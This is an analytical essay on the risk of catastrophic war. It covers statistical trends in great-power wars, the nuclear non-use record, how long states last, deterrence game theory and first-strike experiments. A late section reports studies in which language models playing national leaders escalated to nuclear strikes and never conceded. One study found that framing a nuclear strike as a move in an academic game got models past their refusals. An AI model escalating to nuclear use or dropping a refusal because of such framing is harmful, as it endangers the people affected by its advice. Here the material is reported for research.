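### Whether large wars have become rarer

War is the man-made danger with the longest record. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of all kinds has declined, as states, commerce and cosmopolitan ideas strengthened empathy, self-control and reason. Many scholars call the period since 1945 the long peace, because there has been no war like the two world wars.

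Pinker calculated that if the great powers had kept fighting one another as often as they did between 1495 and 1945, the chance of at most one such war in the next 65 years would have been one in a thousand. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who wrote *Only the Dead* (2019) partly in response, considered only systemic wars, which draw in the great powers as a group, and got a very different result. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, he found about two such wars per century over the past five centuries, or a 2% chance each year. At that rate, the chance of going 70 years without one is 24%, and for the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 it is 19%. The chance would fall below 5%, the usual threshold for ruling out luck, only after about 150 years, in the 2090s.

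The two calculations differ mainly because they count different things. Pinker's answer implies that there were about 14 great-power wars per century before 1945, most of them far smaller than a world war. There is fairly strong evidence that the great powers now fight one another less often, but only weak evidence that the largest wars, which matter most for existential risk, have become rarer.

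In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tests a model by the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson in which the average rate of new wars and the distribution of their sizes stay constant over time. He uses the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War database, which includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. In the model, a war begins about every two years on average, and war sizes follow a power law, so a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. Among the larger wars, each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the number of wars at least that deadly by about 70%.

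Clauset shows how strange such distributions are by imagining that the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 cm tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking past them in random order would see long runs of tiny people, and might wrongly conclude that giants no longer existed.

To see whether the long peace could be a run of this kind, Clauset simulated many histories that kept the dates of the 95 wars but drew each war's size at random from the historical sizes. He counted a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the deadliest quarter. In reality, 19 large wars began in the 117 years to 1939, and only five in the next 64 years. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as those 64 years. If nothing has changed,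 the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War is about 43% per century.

Clauset (2018) estimated in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend. Even with no large wars after 2003, this would take only a few decades less. Clauset says in Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile* that it might take less time using a model with more information, such as who fought and why.

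The 62% figure measures how often such a peaceful period occurs anywhere in a simulated history. That is the right measure for someone who noticed the peace first and then looked for an explanation. But someone who already had a reason to expect a change around 1945, such as the invention of nuclear weapons, could ask how likely those particular 64 years were to be so peaceful. If large wars had continued at their earlier average rate, the chance of five or fewer would have been about 5%, or 10% after allowing for uncertainty about the earlier rate. This suggests a real change but doesn't establish one. Clauset says his results rule out a dramatic change but not a smaller one.

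The result also depends on whether researchers measure deaths in absolute numbers or as a share of world population. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, examined 570 wars from 1816 to 2007, including civil wars. When he divided deaths by world population, he found a probability of at least 66% that war had become less severe after 1947. With absolute numbers, the average probability of a decline never rose above 37%. Other studies have suggested other turning points, including 1950 and 1965.

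Extinction means the death of everyone, so deaths as a share of world population are the more relevant measure of how close wars have come to causing it. They are a worse measure of how readily states fight. Braumoeller points out that deaths per head fall whenever population grows faster than deaths in war, and Clauset adds that dividing by world population amounts to assuming that a war in Yemen would become deadlier if Canada's population doubled. Even the Second World War's battle deaths, about 16.6 million, were less than 1% of the people then alive. No war in these data is anywhere near large enough to threaten humanity's survival, and there is little reason to trust the power law for wars that much larger.

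Braumoeller prefers to measure how readily states fight by counting uses of force, including missile strikes and skirmishes as well as wars, and dividing by the number of pairs of countries that could plausibly fight, which excludes pairs like Bolivia and Botswana. He found essentially no change in this rate over the last 200 years. He told 80,000 Hours that he had hoped Pinker was right, but that he tested three meanings of "decline of war" and found a decline in only one, and only at the end of the Cold War. He also pointed out that wounded soldiers are now much more likely to survive, so a steady number of battle deaths may hide an increase in violence.

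Clauset's data end in 2003 and van Weezel's in 2007, so neither includes Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which has caused far more than 26,625 battle deaths. The war shows that large wars between states have not stopped, but it does not disprove the long peace. At the post-war rate of one large war every 12.8 years, we would expect nearly two between 2004 and 2026, compared with nearly four at the rate before 1940.

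### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

The record for nuclear weapons is shorter and simpler. They were last used in war in August 1945, 81 years ago. If the chance of use has been the same every year since then, a yearly rate of 3.6% would give only a 5% chance of 81 years without use, so 3.6% is the 95% upper bound on that rate. The record gives no useful lower bound, because it is also consistent with a rate of zero.

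The table shows how well several possible histories fit the record, and what each implies for the next century if its latest rate continues.

| Yearly chance of nuclear use since 1945 | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of another century without use |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% throughout | 5% | 3% |
| 1% throughout | 44% | 37% |
| 3% for 45 years, then 0.1% for 36 | 24% | 90% |
| 1.7% for 45 years, then 0.1% for 36 | 45% | 90% |
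| 0.1% for 45 years, then 2.1% for 36 | 45% | 12% |
| 0.01% throughout | 99% | 99% |

The record is less than twice as likely under a constant risk of 1% as under a risk that fell from 3% to 0.1% at the end of the Cold War. Someone who first thought these two histories equally likely would now give the constant risk a probability of 64% and the fall 36%. The record cannot distinguish a constant 1% risk from a milder fall or a large rise, even though these imply very different futures.

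This limitation applies to any record with no events, because the probability of such a record depends only on the cumulative risk. Falling, constant and rising hazards fit the record equally well if their cumulative risk is the same. Waiting would help only slowly, since another century without nuclear use would favour a current rate of 0.1% a year over one of 1% a year by about 2.5 to 1.

The risk may also have been concentrated in a few crises. A world with a one in three chance of nuclear war in 1962 and almost none in any other year would have about a two in three chance of producing this record. We need other kinds of evidence, such as near-misses and changes in weapons and doctrine, to say more about whether the danger has fallen.

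Observer selection is a smaller problem here than with extinction, because most people would have survived a single nuclear strike and would know about it. For the same reason, estimating existential risk requires both the chance of nuclear use and the chance that such use leads to the end of humanity. Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so we can't estimate that second chance from past cases.

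Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, agrees that historical frequencies cannot establish the yearly risk of nuclear war, but thinks it is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. He argues that nuclear war will therefore eventually happen unless international relations change radically. Similarly, if a city has ten murders a year, we can be confident that someone will be murdered there in the next decade, even though every murder is a human choice. Each generation has a reason to leave the problem to the next, because it gets most of the benefits of deterrence while later generations bear most of the expected harm.

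Nuclear war is inevitable if the risk stays constant, but not if it keeps falling fast enough. Rendall recommends looking for a peace that lasts long enough for political or technological change to reduce the threat.

### How long political arrangements last

Any arrangement that keeps the hazard low permanently has to last far longer than political institutions usually do. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied the lifespans of hundreds of premodern states using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. Their Bangladesh Post article, *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, describes their two databases, one of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800 and another of 291 polities.

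The risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off, which allowed a few states to last for millennia. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich an elite may weaken states as they age. Droughts and invasions would then end states that might have survived them when they were younger.

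Other studies find that an empire's risk of collapse does not change with age. Arbesman (2011) examined 41 empires and found that their lifetimes followed an exponential distribution, which is what a constant risk produces. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* gives the average as 220 years. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) also finds an exponential distribution, with a typical lifetime of 300 years.

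These studies disagree about young states, but none of them finds that states become safer as they get older. This is surprising because the weakest states should fail first, which would make the average risk fall with age even if no state ever became stronger. The early loss of weak states may also explain why the risk in Scheffer and colleagues' data stops rising after two centuries.

If a state faces the same risk of ending every year and lasts 300 years on average, it has about a 4% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a one in 300 trillion chance of lasting 10,000. Staying safe would be practically hopeless if it required a single institution to survive for that long.

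But a state can end without disaster. Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that extract resources from a population in a particular territory and impose rules on it. Those institutions can fall while laws, religions, trades and irrigation systems continue under new rulers. Arbesman mentions Kongo Gumi, a Japanese family firm that operated for more than 1,400 years, longer than most states.

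Making the breakdown of an arrangement survivable could reduce existential risk far more than making breakdowns somewhat rarer. Suppose an arrangement breaks down every 300 years on average, and people replace it each time. If each breakdown carries a 50% chance of existential catastrophe, humanity has about a one in 17 million chance of surviving 10,000 years. If each carries a 1% chance, humanity has a 72% chance of surviving that long. A 90% chance would require a risk of about 0.3% per breakdown.

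Premodern states are an imperfect guide to such arrangements. Many fell to outside conquerors, which an arrangement that included every country would not face. Future institutions might also preserve themselves with technology that no ancient state had, such as AI that enforces their rules indefinitely. But when an ancient state collapsed, its neighbours usually survived and people could rebuild, whereas the failure of a worldwide arrangement could affect everyone at once. Inequality and self-serving elites also still exist, and Scheffer says in a University of Exeter article that modern societies cannot expect to be "immune" to the mechanisms that brought down earlier ones.

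States that make an agreement can also disappear. If today's nine nuclear-armed states lasted as long as the empires Ciliberti studied, one would end about every 33 years on average. The end of a nuclear-armed state need not be catastrophic, since the Soviet Union ended in 1991 without a nuclear war, but a lasting agreement would have to survive many such endings.

International orders, the sets of rules and expectations that groups of states share, are a closer historical parallel to an arrangement without central control. Braumoeller thinks differences between these orders explain changes in conflict much better than general human progress does, which offers hope of reducing risk without a world government. But he says nobody knows how to design them to produce as much peace as possible, and past orders did not last long. The Concert of Europe, in which the great powers consulted one another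 to keep the peace after Napoleon's defeat, prevented war between them for about four decades, until the Crimean War.

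## Game theory and experiments on avoiding catastrophe without an enforcer

The Concert of Europe had no authority above it, so it could last only while each great power expected to do better by keeping the peace than by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when such restraint will last without an enforcer. In the simplest case, two rivals choose repeatedly between restraint and cheating, such as secretly building a weapon they agreed to ban. The table gives one side's payoff in a single round.

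| | Rival shows restraint | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Show restraint | 3 | 0 |
| Cheat | 5 | 1 |

If the rivals meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint. If they expect to keep meeting, each can show restraint until the other cheats, then cheat in every later round. Cheating then brings an immediate gain of 2 (5 instead of 3) and a loss of 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If each round counts for a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses add up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint therefore holds if *d* is at least one half, because the later losses are then at least as large as the immediate gain.

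No outside body has to punish the cheater. The threat is believable because, once cooperation has ended, each side does better by cheating than by being the only one to hold back. But permanent mutual cheating is also an equilibrium, so repetition makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it. The fraction *d*, the weight a side gives to the next round, also includes the chance that there will be one. A government that is 60% likely to lose power within a year, and does not care what happens after that, gives next year a weight of at most 0.4 and will cheat.

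### When one blow ends the game

Repeated play sustains restraint only if the victim can still retaliate. If cheating means a surprise attack that destroys the rival, the attacker gets 5 in that round and, with nobody left to punish it, can still get 3 in every later round, the same as under restraint. Attacking then beats restraint by 2, however much the attacker cares about the future. If the survivor could expect 4 a round because it would rule unopposed, caring more about the future would make attacking *more* attractive. During the short American nuclear monopoly, some scientists favoured a preventive war partly because they feared totalitarianism in the long run.

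Retaliation therefore has to be certain enough to deter the first attack. Suppose a government's payoff is 10 if it disarms a rival and −100 if it tries and fails, because the rival strikes back. If *p* is the chance of success, the expected payoff from attacking is 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*). If the payoff from waiting is 0, attacking is better only when *p* is above 100/110, or about 91%.

A rival can keep the chance of success below that level without protecting all its weapons. If it has 20 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 20 is 82%. The attacker would expect to lose more than it gained if a single surviving launcher could inflict the full loss. The ability to retaliate after a surprise attack is called second-strike capability. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, credit submarine-based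 missiles with providing it during the Cold War, because an attacker could not locate them all.

The calculation changes when waiting is dangerous. A government that expects a payoff of −80 from waiting will attack if 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) is greater than −80, which requires *p*, the chance of success, to be above about 18%. The weapons and the loss from failure are the same as before, but the government no longer believes that it can avoid disaster by doing nothing.

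The economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1960 how two sides that both want peace can reach this point. In his example, an armed homeowner meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fear that the other will, and each knows the other has the same fear. If being attacked first is a loss of 100, an expected loss of 80 means the government thinks an attack is 80% likely. The table shows how likely it must think an attack is before striking first is the better choice, depending on how vulnerable the rival's weapons are.

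| Chance that a first strike would disarm the rival | Striking first pays if the chance that the rival is about to attack exceeds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% |
| 5% | 94.5% |

Crisis stability, the absence of pressure to strike first when war seems likely, is high in the last row and very low in the first two. When a first strike has an 80% chance of working, a government should attack if it sees a one in eight chance that the other side is frightened enough to attack. The other side can reason in the same way, so each side's fear can give the other a reason to attack. When a strike has a 5% chance of working, a government should attack only if it is nearly certain that war is coming. It can wait and still retaliate, so its own vulnerability matters less.

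The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders are poor judges of how hostile their rivals are. They tend to see their own military preparations as defensive and the other side's as aggressive, so two countries that only want security can frighten each other into an arms race. A leader's estimate of the chance of attack may therefore be far too high when it matters most.

### What an arrangement without an enforcer needs

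These calculations suggest that such an arrangement is safe only if retaliation can survive an attack, others can detect cheating and identify attackers, few actors can cause a catastrophe, accidents are rare, and attacking does not take far fewer resources than defending. An enforcer could make up for the absence of some of these conditions. Without one, a serious failure of any of them can leave the hazard high.

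The repeated game assumes that each side detects the other's cheating immediately. If cheating stays hidden for two rounds, the cheater collects 5 twice before the punishment begins, and restraint holds only if both sides value the next round at least 71% as much as the current one. With five hidden rounds, they must value it at least 87% as much, and with ten, at least 93%. Inspectors who find a secret weapons programme within a year therefore do much more to sustain an agreement than inspectors who take ten years, even if both always find it eventually.

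False alarms make it dangerous to punish too harshly. If each round carries a 2% chance that the rivals wrongly conclude that somebody has cheated, rivals who never forgive will stop cooperating after about 50 rounds on average. If they instead punished for two rounds and then returned to restraint, they would lose only about 4% of rounds to punishment. This would still deter cheating if they valued each round at 90% of the one before.

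Forgiveness is harder when the two sides disagree about what happened. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes misperception, which is seeing a rival's action inaccurately, from misunderstanding, which is not knowing what the rival saw or how much it now trusts you. Sparta might have misperceived Athens' intentions if a junior Athenian commander had acted more aggressively than his leaders wanted. A misunderstanding could have arisen if Athens had enlarged its navy, thinking both cities regarded this as normal, while Sparta took it as a threat. Athens would then see any Spartan punishment as an unprovoked attack and might retaliate.

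Detection can also conflict with survivability, because a state that shows inspectors where all its missiles are may reveal targets to an enemy. Some arrangements avoid this, for example by letting inspectors count submarines in port without tracking them at sea.

Identifying attackers matters because a victim needs to know whom to punish. An attacker who gains 10 if unidentified and loses 100 if identified is deterred by any chance of identification above about 9%, though no threat of retaliation deters someone who wants everyone to die. The victim must also be willing to retaliate on the evidence it has, and few governments would destroy a country they thought was only 30% likely to be guilty. A pathogen that spreads for weeks before anyone notices it might leave evidence no stronger than that.

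The number of capable actors matters even if each is very careful. If each independently has a 0.01% chance of causing disaster in a given year, 9 actors create a 0.09% chance of disaster per year and about a 9% chance over a century, while 1,000 create a 9.5% chance per year and an over 99.99% chance over a century. For 1,000 actors to be as safe as 9, each would need a yearly chance of about one in 1.1 million. In practice, the risk would vary between actors, and one reckless actor with a 9.5% yearly chance would be as dangerous as 1,000 careful ones. As the number of actors grows, safety depends increasingly on the worst of them, who is also likely to be the hardest to deter.

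Accidents are most dangerous during a crisis. A warning system might always detect a real attack but also give a false alarm on one day in a thousand. In calm times, when the chance of an attack on a given day is perhaps one in 100,000, an alarm means about a 1% chance that missiles are coming. In a severe crisis, when that chance might be one in a hundred, the same alarm means a 91% chance. By the earlier table, that would justify striking first if the strike had a 50% chance of success, but not if it had a 5% chance. Survivable weapons, which lower that chance, thus give leaders a reason to wait and find out whether the alarm is real.

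Meeting one condition can make another problem worse. The Latecomer's *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible*, by Matthew Gentzel and Matthew Southey, describes this as risk compensation, in which leaders use some of their added safety to pursue other goals. When both sides have secure nuclear forces, each may feel freer to start small conflicts, confident that the other will not let them grow into a nuclear war. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox. If secure forces halved the chance that a crisis turned nuclear but led to three times as many crises, the expected number of nuclear wars would rise by half.

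Gentzel and Southey also imagine a switch that could make every nuclear weapon a hundred times weaker. Nuclear war would then be less destructive but more tempting, so the switch might not reduce the expected harm. It would probably still reduce existential risk, even while making war more likely, because a war that kills fewer people is much less likely to end humanity.

### The balance between offence and defence

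The offence–defence balance compares the cost of doing harm with the cost of preventing it. It matters most against actors whom threats cannot deter. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define it more narrowly, for land warfare, as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. They were answering critics who said the concept had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure it.

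The balance between offense and defense can change as both sides spend more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) finds that growing investment first favours the attacker and then the defender in simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling.

An attacker's chance of success can rise and then fall as attacker and defender both get better at finding flaws. Suppose a program has ten hidden flaws, and each side has the same chance of finding any one of them. The attacker succeeds by finding at least one flaw that the defender has missed. If each side finds 1% of flaws, the attacker succeeds about 9.5% of the time. If each finds half, the attacker succeeds about 94% of the time. If each finds 99%, the rate falls back to about 9.5%, because the defender misses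 very few flaws.

This is encouraging where the number of gaps is limited and defenders can close them for good. The pattern less clearly applies to engineered pathogens, since an attacker might keep designing new ones. Even where it holds, the world has to pass through the middle stage, when attackers do best. For a danger that could end humanity, surviving that stage is the main difficulty, and increasing investment on both sides could raise the risk before lowering it.

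*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* also finds that an intermediate case can be the worst, though for a different reason. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. A strong advantage for defence is best, because states need few weapons to keep the peace. With a moderate advantage for offence, they need expensive arsenals, and the wars that do occur are large. With a strong advantage for offence, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. That last result does not apply to existential risk, where a quick and cheap attack might kill everyone.

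Nuclear weapons also show that "defence" can mean protecting cities or protecting the weapons themselves. Cities are very hard to protect from nuclear attack, so offence has the advantage in that sense. But submarines are hard to destroy, so the side that strikes first gains little. Whether states are tempted to strike first depends on how well their weapons can survive an attack. A shield over one side's cities could even weaken stability, if it made that side confident of surviving the few missiles its enemy had left after a first strike.

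### Experiments on sharing the cost of safety

Several research groups have tested whether people can avoid a shared disaster when nobody can force them to contribute. Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed the best-known version in 2008, and *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes its rules. Six people start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, each can put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund for an advertisement about climate change. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps the money they have left. If it falls short, they have a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all of it, depending on the group.

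A fair share is €20 each. The table compares what a player can expect if everyone gives that much and if nobody gives anything.

| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Everyone gives €20 | Nobody gives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 |

At 10%, people who care only about money should let the group fail, so failure is weak evidence about their ability to cooperate. At 90%, everyone does far better if the group succeeds, and no player gains by withdrawing a contribution that the group needs. But everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because no one can reach the target alone with the €40 maximum contribution. Success depends on whether the players trust one another to give enough.

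Most groups missed the target, and even at 90% risk only about half reached it. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that higher risk increased contributions, but that most groups fell only slightly short. Falling slightly short is the worst way to fail, because these groups contributed most of what safety required and still faced the danger. The players could see what everyone had given in the previous round, so a lack of information about one another's contributions does not explain the shortfall.

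*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports another collective-risk experiment, in which groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, even if they came from different cultures. Real free riders ignored the messages, but cooperative players were less likely to give up when the group fell behind.

Milinski's players knew how much their group had to contribute to avoid disaster. In 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an early experiment on what happens when people do not know this threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarises the research that followed, which found that groups usually coordinate well when they know the threshold, but that when it is uncertain, coordination collapses and disaster is almost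 guaranteed. Milinski's results show that groups can fail even when they know the threshold. People still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

Uncertainty about the target can badly undermine cooperation, as a variant of Milinski's game shows. The chance of loss if the group falls short stays at 90%, but the target is equally likely to be anywhere between €80 and €160. Each euro then makes success slightly more likely instead of deciding it, and five-sixths of that benefit goes to other players. Even if the players coordinate, those who care only about their own money will stop when the fund reaches about €95, which leaves a 73% chance of losing everything. The group would do best by giving about €156, which cuts the chance of loss to 5%.

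Most existential dangers resemble the version of the game with an uncertain threshold. Nobody knows how many precautions would prevent an engineered pandemic, and there may be no sharp line between enough and too few. Each country therefore has an incentive to leave precautions to others, a problem Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner avoids by governing the whole world. An agreement could help by replacing the unknown threshold with a clear obligation, such as a minimum standard for every laboratory, so that everyone can see who has done their part.

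### Experiments on striking first

Milinski's players could fail to protect one another, but they could not attack. Abbink and de Haan (2014) studied attacks in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*. Two players earn money over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns very little from then on, and can no longer strike back. Attacking brings no material gain, so players who care only about money, and believe their opponents do too, should leave each other alone.

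In experiments by Abbink, Dong and Huang, up to 80% of participants attacked. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of their game and found no sign that people attacked out of pure nastiness, but a strong fear that others would attack. Mutual trust considerably reduced the hostility. In Simunovic's *The Preemptive Strike Game*, people also paid to attack in supposed self-defence, although they would have earned more by staying passive.

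These results fit the first-strike calculation. In Abbink and de Haan's game, a successful strike always disarms the opponent, so neither player has a second-strike capability, and even slight suspicion can make attacking seem worthwhile. The players are in the same position as Schelling's homeowner and burglar when neither could survive to fire second.

Abbink, Dong and Huang added an arms race. Their players met for 13 rounds and earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 in each of the first 12 by choosing between lotteries. In each of those rounds, they could also buy one "rocket" for AU$1. A strike cost AU$1.50. If the player with more rockets struck, the other was destroyed, losing all previous lottery earnings and 90% of future ones. A strike by the player with fewer rockets destroyed only that player, and if they had equal numbers, a strike by either destroyed both. Players with equal numbers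 therefore had the mutual deterrence that the simpler game lacked.

The basic version let players see each other's rockets. Three variations changed one thing each.

| Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|
| Players cannot see the opponent's rockets | Far fewer strikes, but no significant fall in spending on rockets |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, so the two can never be equal | A dramatic rise in strikes |
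| Players earn their money by bargaining with each other | Fewer strikes, but not necessarily a smaller arms race |

Hiding the rockets probably helped because no attacker could be confident of having more than its opponent. Real states can get the same benefit by keeping the locations of their weapons secret. But the players in this game had no agreement to limit rockets, and secrecy would have made one impossible to verify.

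Waiting can also seem dangerous because the balance of power is shifting. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had a declining power and a rising power bargain in two stages, with the rising power more likely to win a war in the second stage than in the first. The declining power could accept the rising power's offer or fight. There were fewer wars when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising power could commit to future behaviour, and when the two sides could communicate or dealt with each other repeatedly. These findings matter for any technology that could give one country a decisive lead, because its rivals may prefer to fight before it gains that lead.

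Players in these games could lose a few tens of dollars, and they usually decided alone and within minutes. Leaders who risk millions of deaths have advisers, more time and much stronger reasons to hesitate, though they may also have stronger reasons to fear striking too late. An 80% attack rate in the games is therefore almost no evidence of how often nuclear powers would strike. The 81 years without nuclear use show that these powers do not behave like Abbink and de Haan's players.

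The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over, especially where the experiments agree with the theory. Fear can lead people to attack each other even when they have nothing to gain, and they are less tempted to strike when a strike is less certain to succeed. The effect of trade is less certain. Abbink and colleagues point out that the European powers traded heavily with one another before the First World War, while the Cold War blocs traded little and never fought each other directly.

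### Nuclear crises played by language models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated nuclear crises with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as the leaders. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games between two fictional nuclear powers, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement, and neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved.

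In 95% of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in limited strikes on military targets. In 76%, at least one side threatened to attack the other's homeland, and three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Nuclear threats and strikes made the opponent back down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved making a concession.

The rules explain some of this. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so a player could win by launching a devastating attack without suffering the later retaliation that deterrence depends on. The results show what the models did when escalation was a way to win, but they are weak evidence about whether second-strike capability keeps the peace.

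The 95% figure also depends on counting games instead of decisions. The two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would contain at least one strike. A forum critique of Payne's study, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that each model chose tactical strikes or something more severe in at most about 11% of its actions. That rate would still be alarming in a real crisis, since one strike could start a general war.

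The critique is mainly about accidents, in which the simulation replaced a player's chosen action with one that was one to three steps more severe. Every action at the nuclear level, including a threat, had a 5–15% chance of this. It happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. The critique's objections are that accidents could only escalate a conflict, and that some of Payne's totals count them as the models' choices.

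Both objections are fair, although accidents that escalate are the kind that matter for catastrophe. At a 10% rate, seven nuclear-level actions are enough to make at least one accident more likely than not. Payne chose the rate, so the two wars do not show how likely accidental war is, but they illustrate how an extreme threat can leave little room for error even when the player making it intends to go no further.

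GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, and its share of wins rose from none to 75%. Waiting meant certain defeat near the end of a losing game, so the pattern resembles the fall in the attack threshold from 91% to 18%. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the rest of the story.

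*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports another experiment, designed so that launching is the best move. Two countries compete for a resource called "oranium", but only one has nuclear weapons, and it wins at once if it uses them. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the choice was presented as a move in an academic game. The design can test whether wording or language changes a model's willingness to launch, but it can't test deterrence because the victim cannot retaliate.

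Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models show how language models behave, not how people do. They suggest that the models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. Books on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires others to believe it. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so those discussions are missing from the training text. Panda and Reddie acknowledge that this explanation is uncertain, but their main point doesn't depend on it. Simulations like Payne's would bear directly on real crises only if governments let such systems advise them or act for them.

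Even as evidence about language models, the results vary greatly with the experiment's design. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. The researchers varied the country and the wording and repeated every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. Each question stood alone, with no opponent and no way to win. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though the models recommended nuclear threats in 8–22% of answers.

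The answers were also inconsistent. They were the same in all five repetitions for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some repetitions and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% of the time when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. They had no human answers for comparison, so they could not say whether experts would have been more cautious or more consistent.

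Jensen and colleagues' questions about arms control allowed only two answers, to cooperate or not, and two of the models gave the uncooperative answer about 70% of the time. When the researchers repeated a small sample with "none of the above" as a third option, the models selected it in 14 of 24 answers. All 14 answers proposed conditional cooperation, which is the kind of strategy that sustains restraint in the repeated game.

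## Nuclear deterrence during and after the Cold War

Nuclear deterrence is the best-known case of rivals avoiding a catastrophe with no authority above them. Each nuclear power refrains from attacking the others because it expects them to retaliate. If nuclear war was likely in the 1950s and became much less likely once retaliation was certain, deterrence would show that a stable equilibrium can reduce a man-made risk.

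### How the balance formed

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Its arsenal was small, with about fifty bombs in 1948. It did not have to fear nuclear retaliation, although the Soviet army could have overrun western Europe. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, writes that American leaders considered and rejected a preventive war to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a nuclear power, and that Soviet leaders later did the same with China.

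During the 1950s both sides relied mainly on bombers, which are easy targets on the ground. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, warned that a surprise attack could destroy most of the American force at its bases. The United States responded partly by keeping some armed bombers in the air around the clock. This made retaliation more certain but accidents more likely. In 1966 a bomber collided with its tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and in 1968 another crashed near Thule in Greenland. Both times, conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium without a nuclear explosion. The air force ended the flights after the Thule crash.

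Submarines gave missiles better protection from a first strike. The first American submarine with ballistic missiles went on patrol in November 1960, and the Soviet Union had comparable ones by the end of the decade. Because submarines are so hard to find at sea, each side had a second-strike capability by about 1970.

Agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union strengthened the balance. Messages between Washington and Moscow had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so in 1963 the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against missiles, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first.

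None of this reduced the number of weapons. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world's total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, some fifteen years after both superpowers had acquired secure retaliatory forces. By the start of 2026 the total had fallen 83%, to about 12,187. Most of the reduction took place in the 1990s, although officials often credit current or recent treaties.

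### Deterrence and the end of the rivalry

In both 1983 and 1995, both superpowers could have retaliated after a nuclear first strike, so deterrence can't explain why nuclear war seemed so much less likely by 1995. By then their rivalry had ended, which removed most of the reasons for a crisis.

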